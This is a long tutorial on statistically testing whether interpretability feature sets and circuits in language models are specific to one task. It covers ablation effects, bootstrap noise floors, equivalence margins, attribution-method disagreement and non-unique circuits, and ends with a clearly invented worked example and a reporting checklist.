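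The results come mainly from one task and from units chosen because their weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity. In the IOI circuit of GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed a line, all with negative slopes. But a negative slope only means that a head contributes more as the signal weakens, which we would also expect of a backup head. More than one mechanism is probably involved. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair after removing the name movers to two heads that normally suppress the predicted name, and describes the backup heads as working differently.

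Which account is right matters little for a specificity test, because under either one the loss from removing a set can be much smaller than what the set contributes. That loss is the right measure of whether an edit will harm B, since the edited model will compensate in the same way. To learn what the set does in B, researchers also need the result with the later parts frozen.

The scale that Ahmad and colleagues use is helpful for understanding any ablation. They show that setting a neuron to a value $v$ is the same as choosing

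$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta},$$

where $m$ is the midpoint between the neuron's values on the clean and counterfactual prompts, and $\Delta$ is the counterfactual value minus the clean one. Take the neuron from the earlier example, whose activation is 7 for plural subjects and 3 for singular ones. On a plural prompt, a replacement value of 5 gives $\lambda = 0$, which removes the signal. A value of 3 gives −1, and zero gives −2.5. Zeroing the neuron therefore reverses the plural signal at two and a half times its normal strength. On a *singular* prompt, zeroing gives +2.5, which strengthens the correct signal.

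### Cancelling effects and accuracy with room to spare

In this example, zeroing the neuron harms some prompts and helps others. If each unit of $\lambda$ corresponds to 0.10 on the task's metric, plural prompts lose 0.35 and singular prompts gain 0.15. With equal numbers of each, the average loss is 0.10. The average absolute change is 0.25, which better shows how much the neuron matters. But researchers have to compare it with the same measure for control sets, because any ablation that changes the output at all gives a value above zero.

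Effects can also cancel within the set. If set A contains one feature that raises B's metric by 0.30 and another that lowers it by 0.28, and their effects simply add up, removing both lowers the metric by only 0.02. A small total means that removing the whole set barely affects B, but B may still depend on individual features in it. To check, researchers can use a separate set of B prompts to estimate whether each feature helps or harms B, then remove the helpful and harmful features in turn.

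If the metric is accuracy, the score can stay the same despite a large loss of information. Suppose the right answer leads its nearest rival by 5 logits, which makes it 148 times as likely. If removing set A cuts the lead to 1 logit, the right answer is still 2.7 times as likely, so accuracy stays at 100% even though the lead has shrunk by four fifths. Measuring the logit difference on the same ablated runs would reveal this loss. Also, even if the model makes no errors on 200 prompts, its true error rate could be as high as 1.5% at the 95% confidence level.

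### Which checks to run first

It makes sense to test the source task first, because a failure there makes most of the other checks unnecessary. If removing set A harms task A no more than removing matched controls does, researchers should stop and report low measured causal weight. Before discarding the set, they can look for the causes above, such as wrong token positions or a metric that doesn't register small losses.

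If removing the set does affect A, the next step is a *positive control* on B, a removal that ought to harm B. The obvious choice is to remove B's own set, using about the same number of features as set A and the same kind of replacement value, tokens and metric. If that has no effect on B either, the near-zero score for set A is uninformative. Removing only part of B's set also gives an idea of how small an effect the test can detect.

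Researchers should then plot the losses on A and B as they remove more features, in order of importance for A. Stopping at a fixed loss on A gives only one point on this plot. If the loss on A rises while the loss on B stays flat, the result does not depend on one convenient set size. If both stay flat, the sets may be too small. If both stay flat and then rise together, the damage is probably general. Removing control sets of the same sizes would confirm this.

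Several results from Li and Subramani show why testing only one set size is risky. In OLMo-2-1B at the end of training, they built sets for CopyColors from the top 10% and the top 30% of heads and MLP blocks for each prompt. Removing the 10% set did no more damage than removing random components. Removing the 30% set lowered accuracy from at least 93% to 30% or less, while removing random components left it between 38% and 63%. For neurons in their five main models, requiring a neuron to rank highly on 85% of prompts instead of half made the sets much smaller, and necessity fell from about 51 points to between 5 and 19. For addition, by contrast, sets made from the top 1% of heads and blocks were specific to the task in most models, but from 5% upwards, removing other tasks' sets generally did about as much damage as removing addition's own.

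The last step is to decide whether the loss on B is negligible. Failing to find a statistically significant loss isn't enough, since a test with few prompts will often miss a real one. Researchers can instead fix an *equivalence margin* $\delta$, the largest loss or gain they will count as negligible, before they see B's scores. They then conclude that B does not depend on the set only if the whole 90% confidence interval for $R(A \text{ on } B)$ lies between $-\delta$ and $\delta$.

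Suppose the measured loss on B is 0.004 and the margin is 0.05. With a standard error of 0.01, the interval runs from about −0.01 to 0.02, so the loss is negligible by this standard. With a standard error of 0.04, it runs from about −0.06 to 0.07, so the same estimate doesn't settle whether the loss is negligible.

The margin has to be well below the own-task effect. If removing set A costs task A only 0.03, a margin of 0.05 would make the loss on A negligible as well. For a set with an own-task effect of 0.70, a margin of 0.05 or 0.07 seems reasonable, but someone who plans to edit a deployed model may need a stricter one. These are the main possible outcomes:

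| Loss on A | Positive control on B | Interval for the loss on B | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No larger than for matched controls | Not needed | Any | Little measured weight on A; specificity to A not established |
| Well above the margin | No effect | Within the margin | Nothing learned about B |
| Well above the margin | Clear effect | Partly outside the margin | Undecided; more prompts needed |
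| Well above the margin | Clear effect | Within the margin | Specific to A relative to B |
| Well above the margin | Clear effect | Entirely above the margin | B depends on the set too; compare the sizes of the losses |

### Can a weak set still be selective?

If removing a set harms task A by 0.03 and doesn't harm any other task, its effect is still selective, even though it is small. A model may also spread a task over many features that can replace one another, so that each small group looks unimportant. Kharlapenko and colleagues had to remove several hundred latents to seriously impair a task. But when they amplified task-execution latents one at a time, most latents improved performance on exactly one task, with exceptions among similar tasks such as translation.

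That is some evidence that a latent can be selective for a task without having much effect on it. However, Kharlapenko and colleagues normalised and clipped the improvements before comparing them, so the comparison is a better guide to which tasks a latent affects than to how strongly it affects them. Also, amplifying a latent shows what it can do, which may differ from what the model normally uses it for.

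Researchers would first need much more precise measurements to establish selectivity by removing the features. Suppose the losses on A and B are 0.03 and 0.004, and the loss varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 0.20. With 200 prompts per task, the difference of 0.026 is only 1.3 times its standard error. Raising that ratio to three would take about 1,100 prompts per task. The loss on A would also have to exceed the loss from matched controls, and the margin for B would have to be much smaller than 0.03.

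A more convincing test would combine several weak sets that seem to do the same job. If removing each of ten such sets alone reduces performance on A by 0.03, but removing all ten reduces it by 0.60 and still barely affects B, the sets were probably parts of a larger specific mechanism and can replace one another. Removing ten equally large groups of control features would show whether the damage comes simply from removing so many features. If the combined loss on A is still small, the set may have a real and selective effect, but it would be misleading to call it the mechanism for A or to expect its removal to disable A.

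## Whether the result holds for new prompts and other discovery methods

A feature set can pass all of these checks only because of the particular prompts in the test or the method that selected it. Researchers can find out whether this happened by repeating the test on the same model with other prompts, another attribution method or another SAE.

### Resampling the test prompts

The *bootstrap* estimates how much a score would change with a new sample of prompts. Researchers store the metric for every test prompt under every condition: the full model, the empty set and each ablation. If there are 200 prompts, they draw 200 at random with replacement, so some prompts appear several times and others not at all, and recompute the score. They repeat this a few thousand times, and the middle 95% of the scores is an approximate 95% confidence interval. They have to recalculate the score's denominator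 for each draw, because it also depends on the prompts.

Prompts that share a template tend to produce similar losses, so researchers should sample whole templates instead of single prompts. Suppose a test uses 20 prompts from each of ten templates, and losses on prompts with the same template have a correlation of 0.1. The variance of the average loss is then 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times what it would be for unrelated prompts, so the 200 prompts estimate the average about as precisely as 69 unrelated prompts would.

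To compare a task's own set with other tasks' sets, researchers should score all of them on the same prompts, because some prompts are easy to disrupt whichever features are removed. Suppose removing the own set causes a loss 0.05 larger than removing another set does. Both losses have a standard deviation of 0.30 across prompts, and their correlation is 0.8. With 200 different prompts for each set, the standard error of the difference is 0.030, so the difference is 1.7 standard errors. With the same 200 prompts for both, the standard error falls to 0.013, and the difference is 3.7 standard errors. Researchers can share prompts this way only within a column of the removal matrix, where the task stays the same. To compare tasks along a row, they have to resample each task's prompts separately.

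### Allowing for many task pairs

With six tasks, the removal matrix has 30 cells off the diagonal. If no set affected any other task and the 30 tests were independent, testing each at the 5% level would still produce at least one false effect 79% of the time. Dividing the threshold by 30 prevents this, but makes real effects harder to detect. A less wasteful method is to recompute the whole matrix in each bootstrap draw and record the largest deviation anywhere in it, in standard errors:

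$$c = \text{95th percentile of } \max_{A \neq B} \frac{|R^*(A \text{ on } B) - R(A \text{ on } B)|}{\mathrm{SE}(A \text{ on } B)},$$

where $R^*$ is the removal effect in one draw. The intervals $R \pm c \cdot \mathrm{SE}$ then contain all 30 true values at once about 95% of the time. Cells in the same column share prompts, so their errors tend to move together, and $c$ can be smaller than it would be for independent tests.

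Researchers who test six feature sets and report the one that looks most specific need to correct for multiple comparisons, because testing more sets makes it more likely that one will look specific by chance. They don't need this correction if they name one set in advance and call it specific only if every comparison task passes its equivalence test, since adding tasks then makes the claim harder to establish.

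### A noise floor for transfer between variants

In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) used the bootstrap to decide whether circuits transfer between variants of a single task. Their four tasks were IOI, addition, continuing a repeated sequence, and *entity binding*, in which the prompt lists what is in each of several boxes and the model must name the contents of one. Each pair of variants differed in one respect, such as the number of boxes, the position of the box asked about, or whether people had names or were called "Person X" and "Person Y". For each of 32 variants, they ranked the connections with EAP-IG on 600 prompts, kept the top 5%, and ran the keep-only test on 200 other prompts.

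To see how much a score varies when nothing has really changed, they drew two bootstrap samples from a variant's test set and scored its own circuit on both. They did this 2,000 times and took the 95th percentile of the absolute difference as the variant's *noise floor*, $\epsilon$. A circuit for variant $i$ fails to transfer to variant $j$ if

$$F(j \text{ on } j) - F(i \text{ on } j) > \max(\epsilon_i, \epsilon_j).$$

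Both scores on the left come from the same test prompts. The median floor was 5.6 percentage points of faithfulness. On one variant, the floor was about 122 points because the full model and the empty set scored almost the same, and Rai and colleagues dropped the only pair that included it. These are the results for the other 136 pairs, over three models:

| Task | Both directions transfer | Only one does | Neither does |
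|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Chance cannot explain why 100 of the 272 transfers failed. Two independent samples differ by more than the floor 5% of the time, and in a given direction 2.5% of the time. Chance would therefore produce about 7 failures if the two circuits' scores on the same prompts were unrelated, and fewer if the scores were positively correlated.

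However, a failure can be small. On addition, the noise floors were only 1.3 to 3.1 points and no circuit fell more than about 3 points short of the target's own circuit, yet two of the five pairs count as one-way. Even among the seven pairs that failed in both directions, one circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on the other variant, compared with 0.98 for that variant's own circuit. Researchers can use a noise floor to tell whether a shortfall is real, but they also need to set a margin to decide whether it is large enough to matter.

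Rai and colleagues suggest that when transfer works in only one direction, one variant's mechanism may include the other's, or the two may partly overlap. A weak circuit can also produce this result. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the three-box circuit for entity binding failed to transfer to eight boxes, scoring 0.44, but it scored only 0.41 on its own variant. The eight-box circuit scored 1.06 on its own variant and 1.55 with three boxes.

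The floor also leaves out variation in the circuit, which stays the same in every draw. Circuits found on separate halves of the same variant's prompts overlapped by only 0.58, so new discovery prompts would have changed many of the connections. A stricter floor would come from repeating the search on other prompts and measuring how far the second circuit falls short of the first.

### When a dataset contains more than one mechanism

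Some of the shortfalls between variants of a task are as large as those between tasks. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the circuit for questions about the first of eight boxes scored 0.52 on questions about the last box, while the circuit found for that variant scored 0.91. A circuit for entity binding with two boxes scored 0.50 on IOI, while IOI's own circuit scored 1.06. If the second result is evidence that a circuit is specific to entity binding, the first is nearly as strong evidence that a circuit is specific to questions about the first box.

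The opposite error is to treat a mixture of tasks as one task. Rai and colleagues found a single circuit for a dataset that was half addition and half entity binding. It scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. In contrast, the circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the circuit for entity binding alone scored 0.12 on addition. Of the mixed circuit's connections, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the one for addition, 55% only in the one for entity binding, and 2% in neither. The mixed circuit's high score on its own task does not show that it combines two fairly separate circuits.

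A circuit can cover a task that makes up only a minority of the dataset used to find it. In GPT-2 small, a circuit found on a dataset of 30% IOI and 70% sequence completion did 88% as well on IOI as a circuit found on IOI alone. So if a substantial minority of the prompts in a "task" dataset are ones the model handles differently, the resulting set may include features for both kinds of prompt, and testing it on other tasks won't separate them. Researchers should report the set's effect on its own task separately for each template or variant. If removing the set destroys performance on one variant but leaves another intact, the task named in the claim is too broad.

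Researchers who don't know the relevant subgroups can look for them before the search. Rai and colleagues clustered prompts by which connections scored highly on each one, then found a circuit for each cluster. In the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, the two variants mostly fell into separate clusters. The resulting circuits showed a clear boundary between the variants in four of those seven pairs, compared with two for random groupings. For the other pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping, so the clusters are hypotheses that still need testing.

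### Two attribution methods, two feature sets

The attribution method can affect which components are selected more than the task does. When Li and Subramani ranked heads and MLP blocks with both EAP-IG and RelP, the two sets for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average, while EAP-IG sets for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. For sets of 24 components, that is about 9 in common between methods and 17 between tasks. The overlap between methods was even lower for neurons, at 0.16.

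The sets also contain different kinds of components. For IOI in Gemma-2-2B, the EAP-IG set was 95% MLP blocks, while the RelP set was 81% attention heads. A researcher using EAP-IG might therefore describe how MLP blocks process names, while one using RelP might describe how attention heads copy them.

The methods may disagree partly because they measure importance at different inputs. Li and Subramani calculated RelP's coefficients at the counterfactual input, whereas EAP-IG averages slopes along the path between the counterfactual and clean inputs. If a component only works together with others, it can look useless at the counterfactual input, where the others' signals are missing, but matter further along the path. The two methods can then rank it differently without either ranking being simply wrong.

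A claim about "the" features for a task is therefore too strong if it rests on one method. Researchers who used only EAP-IG have tested the set it selected from certain units, at a certain size, and they should say so. The measured effects of removing that set are still real. But whether a set appears specific can also depend on the method. For heads and MLP blocks in Gemma-2-2B, the mean specificity gap was 0.4 points with EAP-IG and 13.1 with RelP. Neurons had a clear gap under both methods, of 26.0 and 17.9 points respectively. Neurons were therefore more specific than large components under both methods, although the two methods selected mostly different neurons.

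A keep-only test can change its verdict for a less interesting reason. Rai and colleagues also used edge attribution patching (EAP), the simpler method that EAP-IG improves on. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the entity-binding circuit scored about the same on IOI under both methods, but IOI's own circuit did not:

| Method | Entity-binding circuit on IOI | IOI circuit on IOI | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
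| EAP-IG | 0.50 | 1.06 | 0.47 |
| EAP | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.96 |

Under EAP, the two circuits look interchangeable on IOI, mainly because EAP found a poor circuit for IOI. Across all the variants, 17 of 59 EAP circuits scored below 0.3 on their own prompts, so their failure elsewhere is little evidence that they are task-specific. Before comparing methods, researchers should check that both produce sets that score adequately on their own tasks.

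If both methods produce good sets, it helps to remove the shared features and each method's unique features in separate tests. If removing the shared features causes most of the damage to the source task and little to other tasks, the claim of task specificity can be based on those features.

### Different sets that do the same task

Most formal tests of circuits have examined one circuit on its own task. Li and Subramani credit Shi and colleagues (2024) with statistical tests for necessity, sufficiency and minimality (having no superfluous parts). None of these properties implies that the circuit is unique.

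Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, set out to find alternatives. They trained a mask over the connections of GPT-2 small, with every connection outside the mask set to zero. Given an earlier set $R$, they trained a new mask to minimise

$$L_{\text{task}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{size}} + \beta\,L_{\text{rest}} + \frac{\gamma}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R} \sigma(l_e).$$

The first three terms favour a set that does the task, has few connections, and leaves the rest of the model unable to do the task. The last term penalises reuse of connections from $R$. In this term, $E$ is the set of all connections and $\sigma(l_e)$, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the mask favours keeping connection $e$.

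Chen and colleagues found two sets of connections for IOI, one of 1,158 and one of 1,289. Each set alone gave 100% accuracy, and keeping only the connections outside it gave about 46%. The sets shared 96 connections, an overlap of 4.1%. They call this close to chance, though two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 connections. On eight other tasks, pairs of sets with accuracies between 91% and 100% overlapped by 5 to 11%.

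The penalty is hardly necessary. Without it, the sets for IOI found from 20 random starting points were 99.95% accurate on average, and only 20 connections appeared in all of them, compared with 11 with the penalty. This count cannot rise as researchers add sets, but 20 random sets of this size would almost certainly have no connection common to all of them. The search evidently tends to select a few particular connections, while the rest can vary widely.

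Chen and colleagues' results don't fully support their conclusion that several mechanisms for the same task are active in the model at once. Removing the first set makes the model fail, even though 93% of the second set's connections remain. The second set is therefore not an independent mechanism that keeps working without the first. Either the connections the two sets share are crucial, or connections outside both sets interfere once the first is gone. A trained mask can also find combinations of connections that produce the right answers but aren't how the full model produces them, as in the nonsense-task control.

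The existence of equally good sets is enough to matter for specificity, because some may be specific to the task and others not. Chen and colleagues attribute such sets to many small contributions adding up, so different selections can give nearly the same total. Suppose ten features each add 0.2 to the right answer's lead on task A, and nothing else affects it. Any five of them give a lead of 1.0, and there are 252 ways to choose five. Now suppose task B depends equally on features 6 to 10 and on nothing else. Removing features 1 to 5 halves the lead on A and leaves B intact. Removing features 6 to 10 also halves the lead on A, but destroys B. Tests that use only task A can't distinguish the two sets, even though only the first is specific to A.

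Showing that one feature set is specific to task A does not show that A has its own mechanism. One specific set may be enough to disable A without harming B. But a researcher who wants to explain how the model does A should also find several alternative sets and report how their effects on other tasks vary.

Some of the apparent freedom in which set is found comes from the training objective. Chen and colleagues also tried Edge Pruning, which also trains a mask. When they trained the mask only to get the IOI answers right, the lowest overlap between two sets was 0.06. When they trained it to match the full model's whole output distribution, the lowest overlap was 0.34. Matching the whole distribution makes the set more reproducible, but it may also bring in connections for general prediction that other tasks need.

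Non-uniqueness and variation within a task can also be hard to tell apart. Chen and colleagues reduced their IOI sets to a chain of three connections that was 86.7% accurate on its own. When they prohibited all three connections, they found no IOI set above 80% accuracy, so the chain looked necessary. But when they separated the prompts by which of the two people comes first, they found sparse sets without the chain that did well on each order.

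### Which repetitions are worth their cost

Every specificity test should include bootstrapping of the stored scores, since it takes no new model runs. Testing new prompts also takes little compute. With six sets, six tasks and 200 prompts per task, running the full model, the empty set and every ablation takes 9,600 runs, not counting control sets. The new prompts should use different templates and wording, since more prompts from the same templates mostly narrow the interval around a result that may hold only for those templates.

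The next step is to search for features again with a second method, RelP. Ranking features on 1,000 prompts for each of six tasks takes about 12,000 forward and 6,000 backward passes, and scoring the new sets takes another 7,200 runs. It is best to rerun the first method on new discovery prompts as well. Otherwise, researchers cannot tell how much of the difference between the two methods comes from each method's variation between prompt samples.

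Repeating the test with a second SAE takes about the same effort if a suitable one is public, and far more if researchers have to train it. Li and Subramani would have needed 108 new SAEs to cover every layer of their other four models. They tried larger public SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, but only to check reuse and necessity on three tasks, so it is unclear whether the sets would still have been specific. The latents of two SAEs do not match one to one, so researchers have to compare the removal matrices instead of the members of the sets. Using a second SAE matters most when the claim names particular latents. If the second SAE gives a set with the same effect on the source task but a much larger effect on other tasks, the specificity came from how the first SAE divided up the activations.

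## A complete test worked through with numbers

The tasks, feature sets and scores in this example are invented. Suppose researchers test one language model on three tasks, A, B and C. For each task, they rank SAE latents on one group of prompts and keep the top 100. Set P comes from task A, set Q from task B and set R from task C. They then remove each set while the model does all three tasks, using 200 new prompts per task, by replacing each latent's activation with its mean on the test task. Their metric is the logit difference between the right and wrong answers.

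Before looking at any cross-task scores, they set two rules. First, they will conclude that a task depends on a set only if removing the set does more damage than removing any of 199 matched control sets. This corresponds to a *p*-value of 1/200 = 0.005, which is below the threshold for nine comparisons (0.05/9 = 0.0056). Second, they will call a loss negligible only if its whole 90% confidence interval lies within 0.07 of zero, on the scale from empty set to full model.

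The controls use nearly all of the compute. The full model, the empty set and the three removals take 3,000 runs, while 199 controls for each of the nine combinations of set and task take 358,200. Researchers with less compute could use fewer controls for the other tasks and keep all 199 for each set's own task, because the first decision is based on that task.

### From raw scores to losses

These are the average logit differences:

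| | Task A | Task B | Task C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Empty set | 0.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Without P | 1.2 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Without Q | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Without R | 3.98 | 4.99 | 2.88 |

The full model scores 4.0 higher than the empty set on every task, so each loss is the drop in score divided by 4.0. Removing P lowers the score on A from 4.0 to 1.2, a loss of 2.8/4.0 = 0.70. Removing R lowers the score on C from 3.0 to 2.88, a loss of 0.12/4.0 = 0.03. The next table gives all nine losses, with each set's loss on its own task in bold. The last two columns compare that loss with the set's mean loss on the other two tasks.

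| Set removed | Loss on A | Loss on B | Loss on C | Own-task loss minus mean of the others | Own-task loss divided by mean of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | **0.70** | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.66 | 19 |
| Q | 0.50 | **0.60** | 0.45 | 0.125 | 1.3 |
| R | 0.005 | 0.0025 | **0.03** | 0.026 | 8 |
| Matched controls | 0 to 0.05 | 0 to 0.05 | 0 to 0.05 | | |

The last two columns compare each set's effects across tasks. The specificity gap that Li and Subramani use instead compares the effects of different sets on each task. It would rank B first, at 0.60 − 0.026 = 0.57, compared with 0.45 for A and −0.21 for C. B's gap is large because P and R barely affect B, but that doesn't make Q specific to B.

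### The verdict on each set

P passes both parts of the test. Removing it causes a loss of 0.70 on A, far more than removing any control set does. With a standard error of 0.01, the 90% interval for the loss is 0.034 to 0.066 on B and 0.009 to 0.041 on C, so both losses are negligible by the rule. The test can also detect damage to B and C, because removing Q, a set of the same size, causes losses of 0.60 on B and 0.45 on C. P is therefore specific to A relative to B and C.

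The result for B is close, though. With a standard error of 0.015, the interval would reach 0.075 and the comparison with B would be undecided. A margin of 0.05 would also leave it undecided. Readers therefore need to see the margin and the interval as well as the verdict.

The model may still get many of A's prompts right without P, because a logit difference of 1.2 makes the right answer 3.3 times as likely as the wrong one.

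Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, report a real result that resembles P. They trained transformers to predict the next step of short formal proofs. Some proofs needed one logical rule and others combined several. In one model, they removed the parts of each combined task's circuit that were not in the circuits for its component rules. Accuracy on the five combined tasks fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, while accuracy on the single-rule tasks stayed at 99.5% or above. When Sheng and Fu compared smaller groups of these parts with matched parts from the rest of the circuit, the more selective group varied by task. Their evidence is therefore weaker than the invented evidence for P, which beats every control.

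All three tasks depend on Q. If each loss has a standard error of 0.01, the difference of 0.125 between B's loss and the average of the other two is about ten times its own standard error, so B almost certainly depends on Q more than A and C do. But a statistically significant difference between tasks is not enough for specificity. A loses 83% as much as B, and C loses 75% as much, so anyone who removed Q to disable B would badly damage the other two tasks.

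R gets no verdict on specificity, and its numbers are the most misleading. Its ratio of 8 looks much better than Q's 1.3, and its loss of 0.03 on C is three standard errors above zero, but the matched controls lose up to 0.05. Suppose that 79 of the 199 controls lose at least 0.03, which gives a *p*-value of 80/200, or 0.40. Removing R is then no worse for C than removing 100 arbitrary latents with similar activity.

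CircuitKIT, the software library from Seth and colleagues, has a similar safeguard for keep-only tests. It divides a circuit's faithfulness on the target task by its faithfulness on the source task and marks the result invalid if the source score is close to zero. Researchers could apply the same rule to removal tests by leaving the ratio blank unless the own-task loss exceeds that of the controls.

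The model may still use the latents in R for C, despite the result for R. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, point out that an ablation may have no effect because the model distributes the information more widely. The matrix also suggests that the search for C's features went wrong, since removing Q hurts performance on C fifteen times as much as removing R. The search for R must have missed many of the features in Q that C depends on, or ranked them too low to make the top 100.

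### Enlarging R

The researchers next remove the 900 highest-ranked latents for C, which include the original 100. The logit differences fall to 1.8 on A, 3.0 on B and 0.2 on C. They also draw new controls of 900 latents each:

| | Loss on A | Loss on B | Loss on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 900 latents for C | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Matched controls | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

C now depends heavily on the set, but so do A and B. The loss on C exceeds the mean of the other two by 0.175, and the ratio has dropped from 8 to 1.3. General damage explains only 0.10 of each loss, so A, B and C share the larger set.

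P and the enlarged R are easy to compare because each does 0.70 damage to its source task. P does an average of 0.0375 damage to the other tasks, and the enlarged R does 0.525, or 14 times as much. *When Circuits Are Too Broad* recommends plotting the effect on the target task against the damage to other tasks at several intervention strengths, which it calls a "specificity frontier". Here the researchers would vary the number of latents. With damage to other tasks on the horizontal axis, P would be level with the enlarged R but much further to the left. They should extend P's curve to 900 latents too, because the verdict on P so far applies only to 100.

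The larger set could still contain a smaller one that is specific to C. For instance, the 900 latents may include most of Q, which would explain much of the damage to A and B. To test this, the researchers can remove only the latents in the larger set that are not in Q. If the losses on A and B fall to about 0.10 while the loss on C stays well above that, those latents are a candidate for a set specific to C.

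That candidate would need a test on new prompts, because the researchers would have chosen it after seeing these results. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) makes the general point that if researchers drop one estimator after another until one succeeds, they have done a search, and the final success is not evidence. The same applies to trying several set sizes, so researchers should report results for every size they try.

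### Keeping only Q

The researchers also keep Q and ablate everything else. The logit differences are then 0.6 on A, 3.8 on B and −0.2 on C. On B, the faithfulness is (3.8 − 1.0)/4.0 = 0.70. The table lists the faithfulness scores with the losses from removing Q. Its third row shows how much the rest of the model retains without Q, which is 1 minus the loss.

| | Task A | Task B | Task C |
|---|---|---|---|
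| Loss when Q is missing | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Faithfulness with only Q | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Faithfulness with everything except Q | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Sum of the last two rows | 0.65 | 1.10 | 0.75 |

The bottom row would be 1 for every task if the two contributions were additive. On A it is 0.65, so about a third of the performance appears only when Q and other features work together. On C, this share is a quarter. On B, the sum is slightly above 1, which suggests that Q and the rest of the model can partly replace each other.

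The removal test shows that all three tasks need Q, but Q alone is enough mainly for B. With only Q intact, the model gives the wrong answer on C a slightly higher probability than the right one. Researchers who ran only the test that keeps Q intact would have seen 0.70 on B and an average of 0.175 on the other tasks, and might well have mistakenly called Q specific to B.

### What to report

Missing details can make two studies impossible to compare. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same behaviour. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their results couldn't be compared because their methods differed.

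How researchers break ties can affect the result. Sheng and Fu compared the ten highest-scoring attention heads in two versions of their model, where many heads had equal scores. The two sets had an overlap of 0.67 when they broke ties by the order in which the heads were listed, but only 0.03 when they broke ties at random. Similarly, if many latents tie for the last places in a set of 100, the order in which the software lists them could determine which ones the researchers remove.

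A report of a specificity test should state:

- the source task, the comparison tasks, the thresholds and the margin, and whether the researchers fixed them before seeing the cross-task scores
- the model, the prompt templates, how the counterfactuals differ, and how many prompts served for selection and for scoring
- the type of feature, the layers and token positions, and, for latents, which SAE they come from and what happened to its error term
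- the attribution method, the rule for combining prompts, the rule for breaking ties, and every set size that the researchers tried
- how much the set changes when they repeat the search on resampled prompts
- the replacement values, and whether later parts of the model could compensate
- the raw score of the full model, the empty set and every removal on every task
- the full matrix of losses with confidence intervals, and whether any summary reads it by set or by task
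- how the control sets were matched, how many there were, and the range of their losses on each task
- the positive control for each comparison task
- the keep-only scores, if the researchers ran that test, including each set's score on its own task
- the sets that failed, such as R
- the main assumptions behind the causal claim, and which result would overturn it

For the item on resampled prompts, *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) suggests an average overlap of at least 0.8 over 100 or more resamples as a minimum for calling a circuit stable. Two sets of 100 latents would need to share about 89 to reach 0.8. This standard is reasonable for a claim about particular latents. For a claim about the effect of removing the set, it matters more that the new sets produce similar losses on all three tasks.

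The last item, from Lin and Liu, is to list the assumptions behind a causal claim, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if it failed. They found no section on such assumptions in the ten papers they examined most closely. For P, one assumption is that B has no backup that takes over when P is missing. The researchers could test this by freezing the later parts of the model. If the loss on B then rose from 0.05 to 0.40, they could still say that removing P spares B, but they could no longer say that B makes little use of P.

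Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour. A report could include every item above and still rely on comparison tasks that were too easy to pass.

### How to word the conclusions

Mechanistic Validity, the website that hosts *D06 — Cross-Task Transfer*, offers a useful format for conclusions. The example in its *Verdict Tier 3* states a claim about the name-mover heads in GPT-2 small, then lists the tests the claim has passed, the questions still open, and the model and prompts it covers. It reports specificity as a "selectivity index" of 14.2 relative to verb agreement. Readers also need the two effects used to calculate such an index, as R's ratio of 8 shows.

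These sentences would be accurate for the invented results:

| Set | Conclusion that the results support | Conclusion that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| P | "Removing P cost A 0.70, more than any matched control did, and cost B and C less than our margin of 0.07. On these prompts, P is specific to A relative to B and C." | "P is the model's mechanism for A." |
| Q | "Removing Q cost A, B and C 0.50, 0.60 and 0.45, so all three depend on it. Q alone retains 0.70 of performance on B, but at most 0.20 on the others." | "Q is specific to B, because it can do B and can't do A or C." |
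| R, 100 latents | "Removing R cost C 0.03, which is within the range of matched controls. We can't say whether R is specific to C." | "R matters eight times as much for C as for the other tasks." |
| R, 900 latents | "Removing the top 900 latents for C cost A, B and C 0.55, 0.50 and 0.70, against 0.10 for controls. All three tasks depend on this larger set." | "C has no features of its own." |
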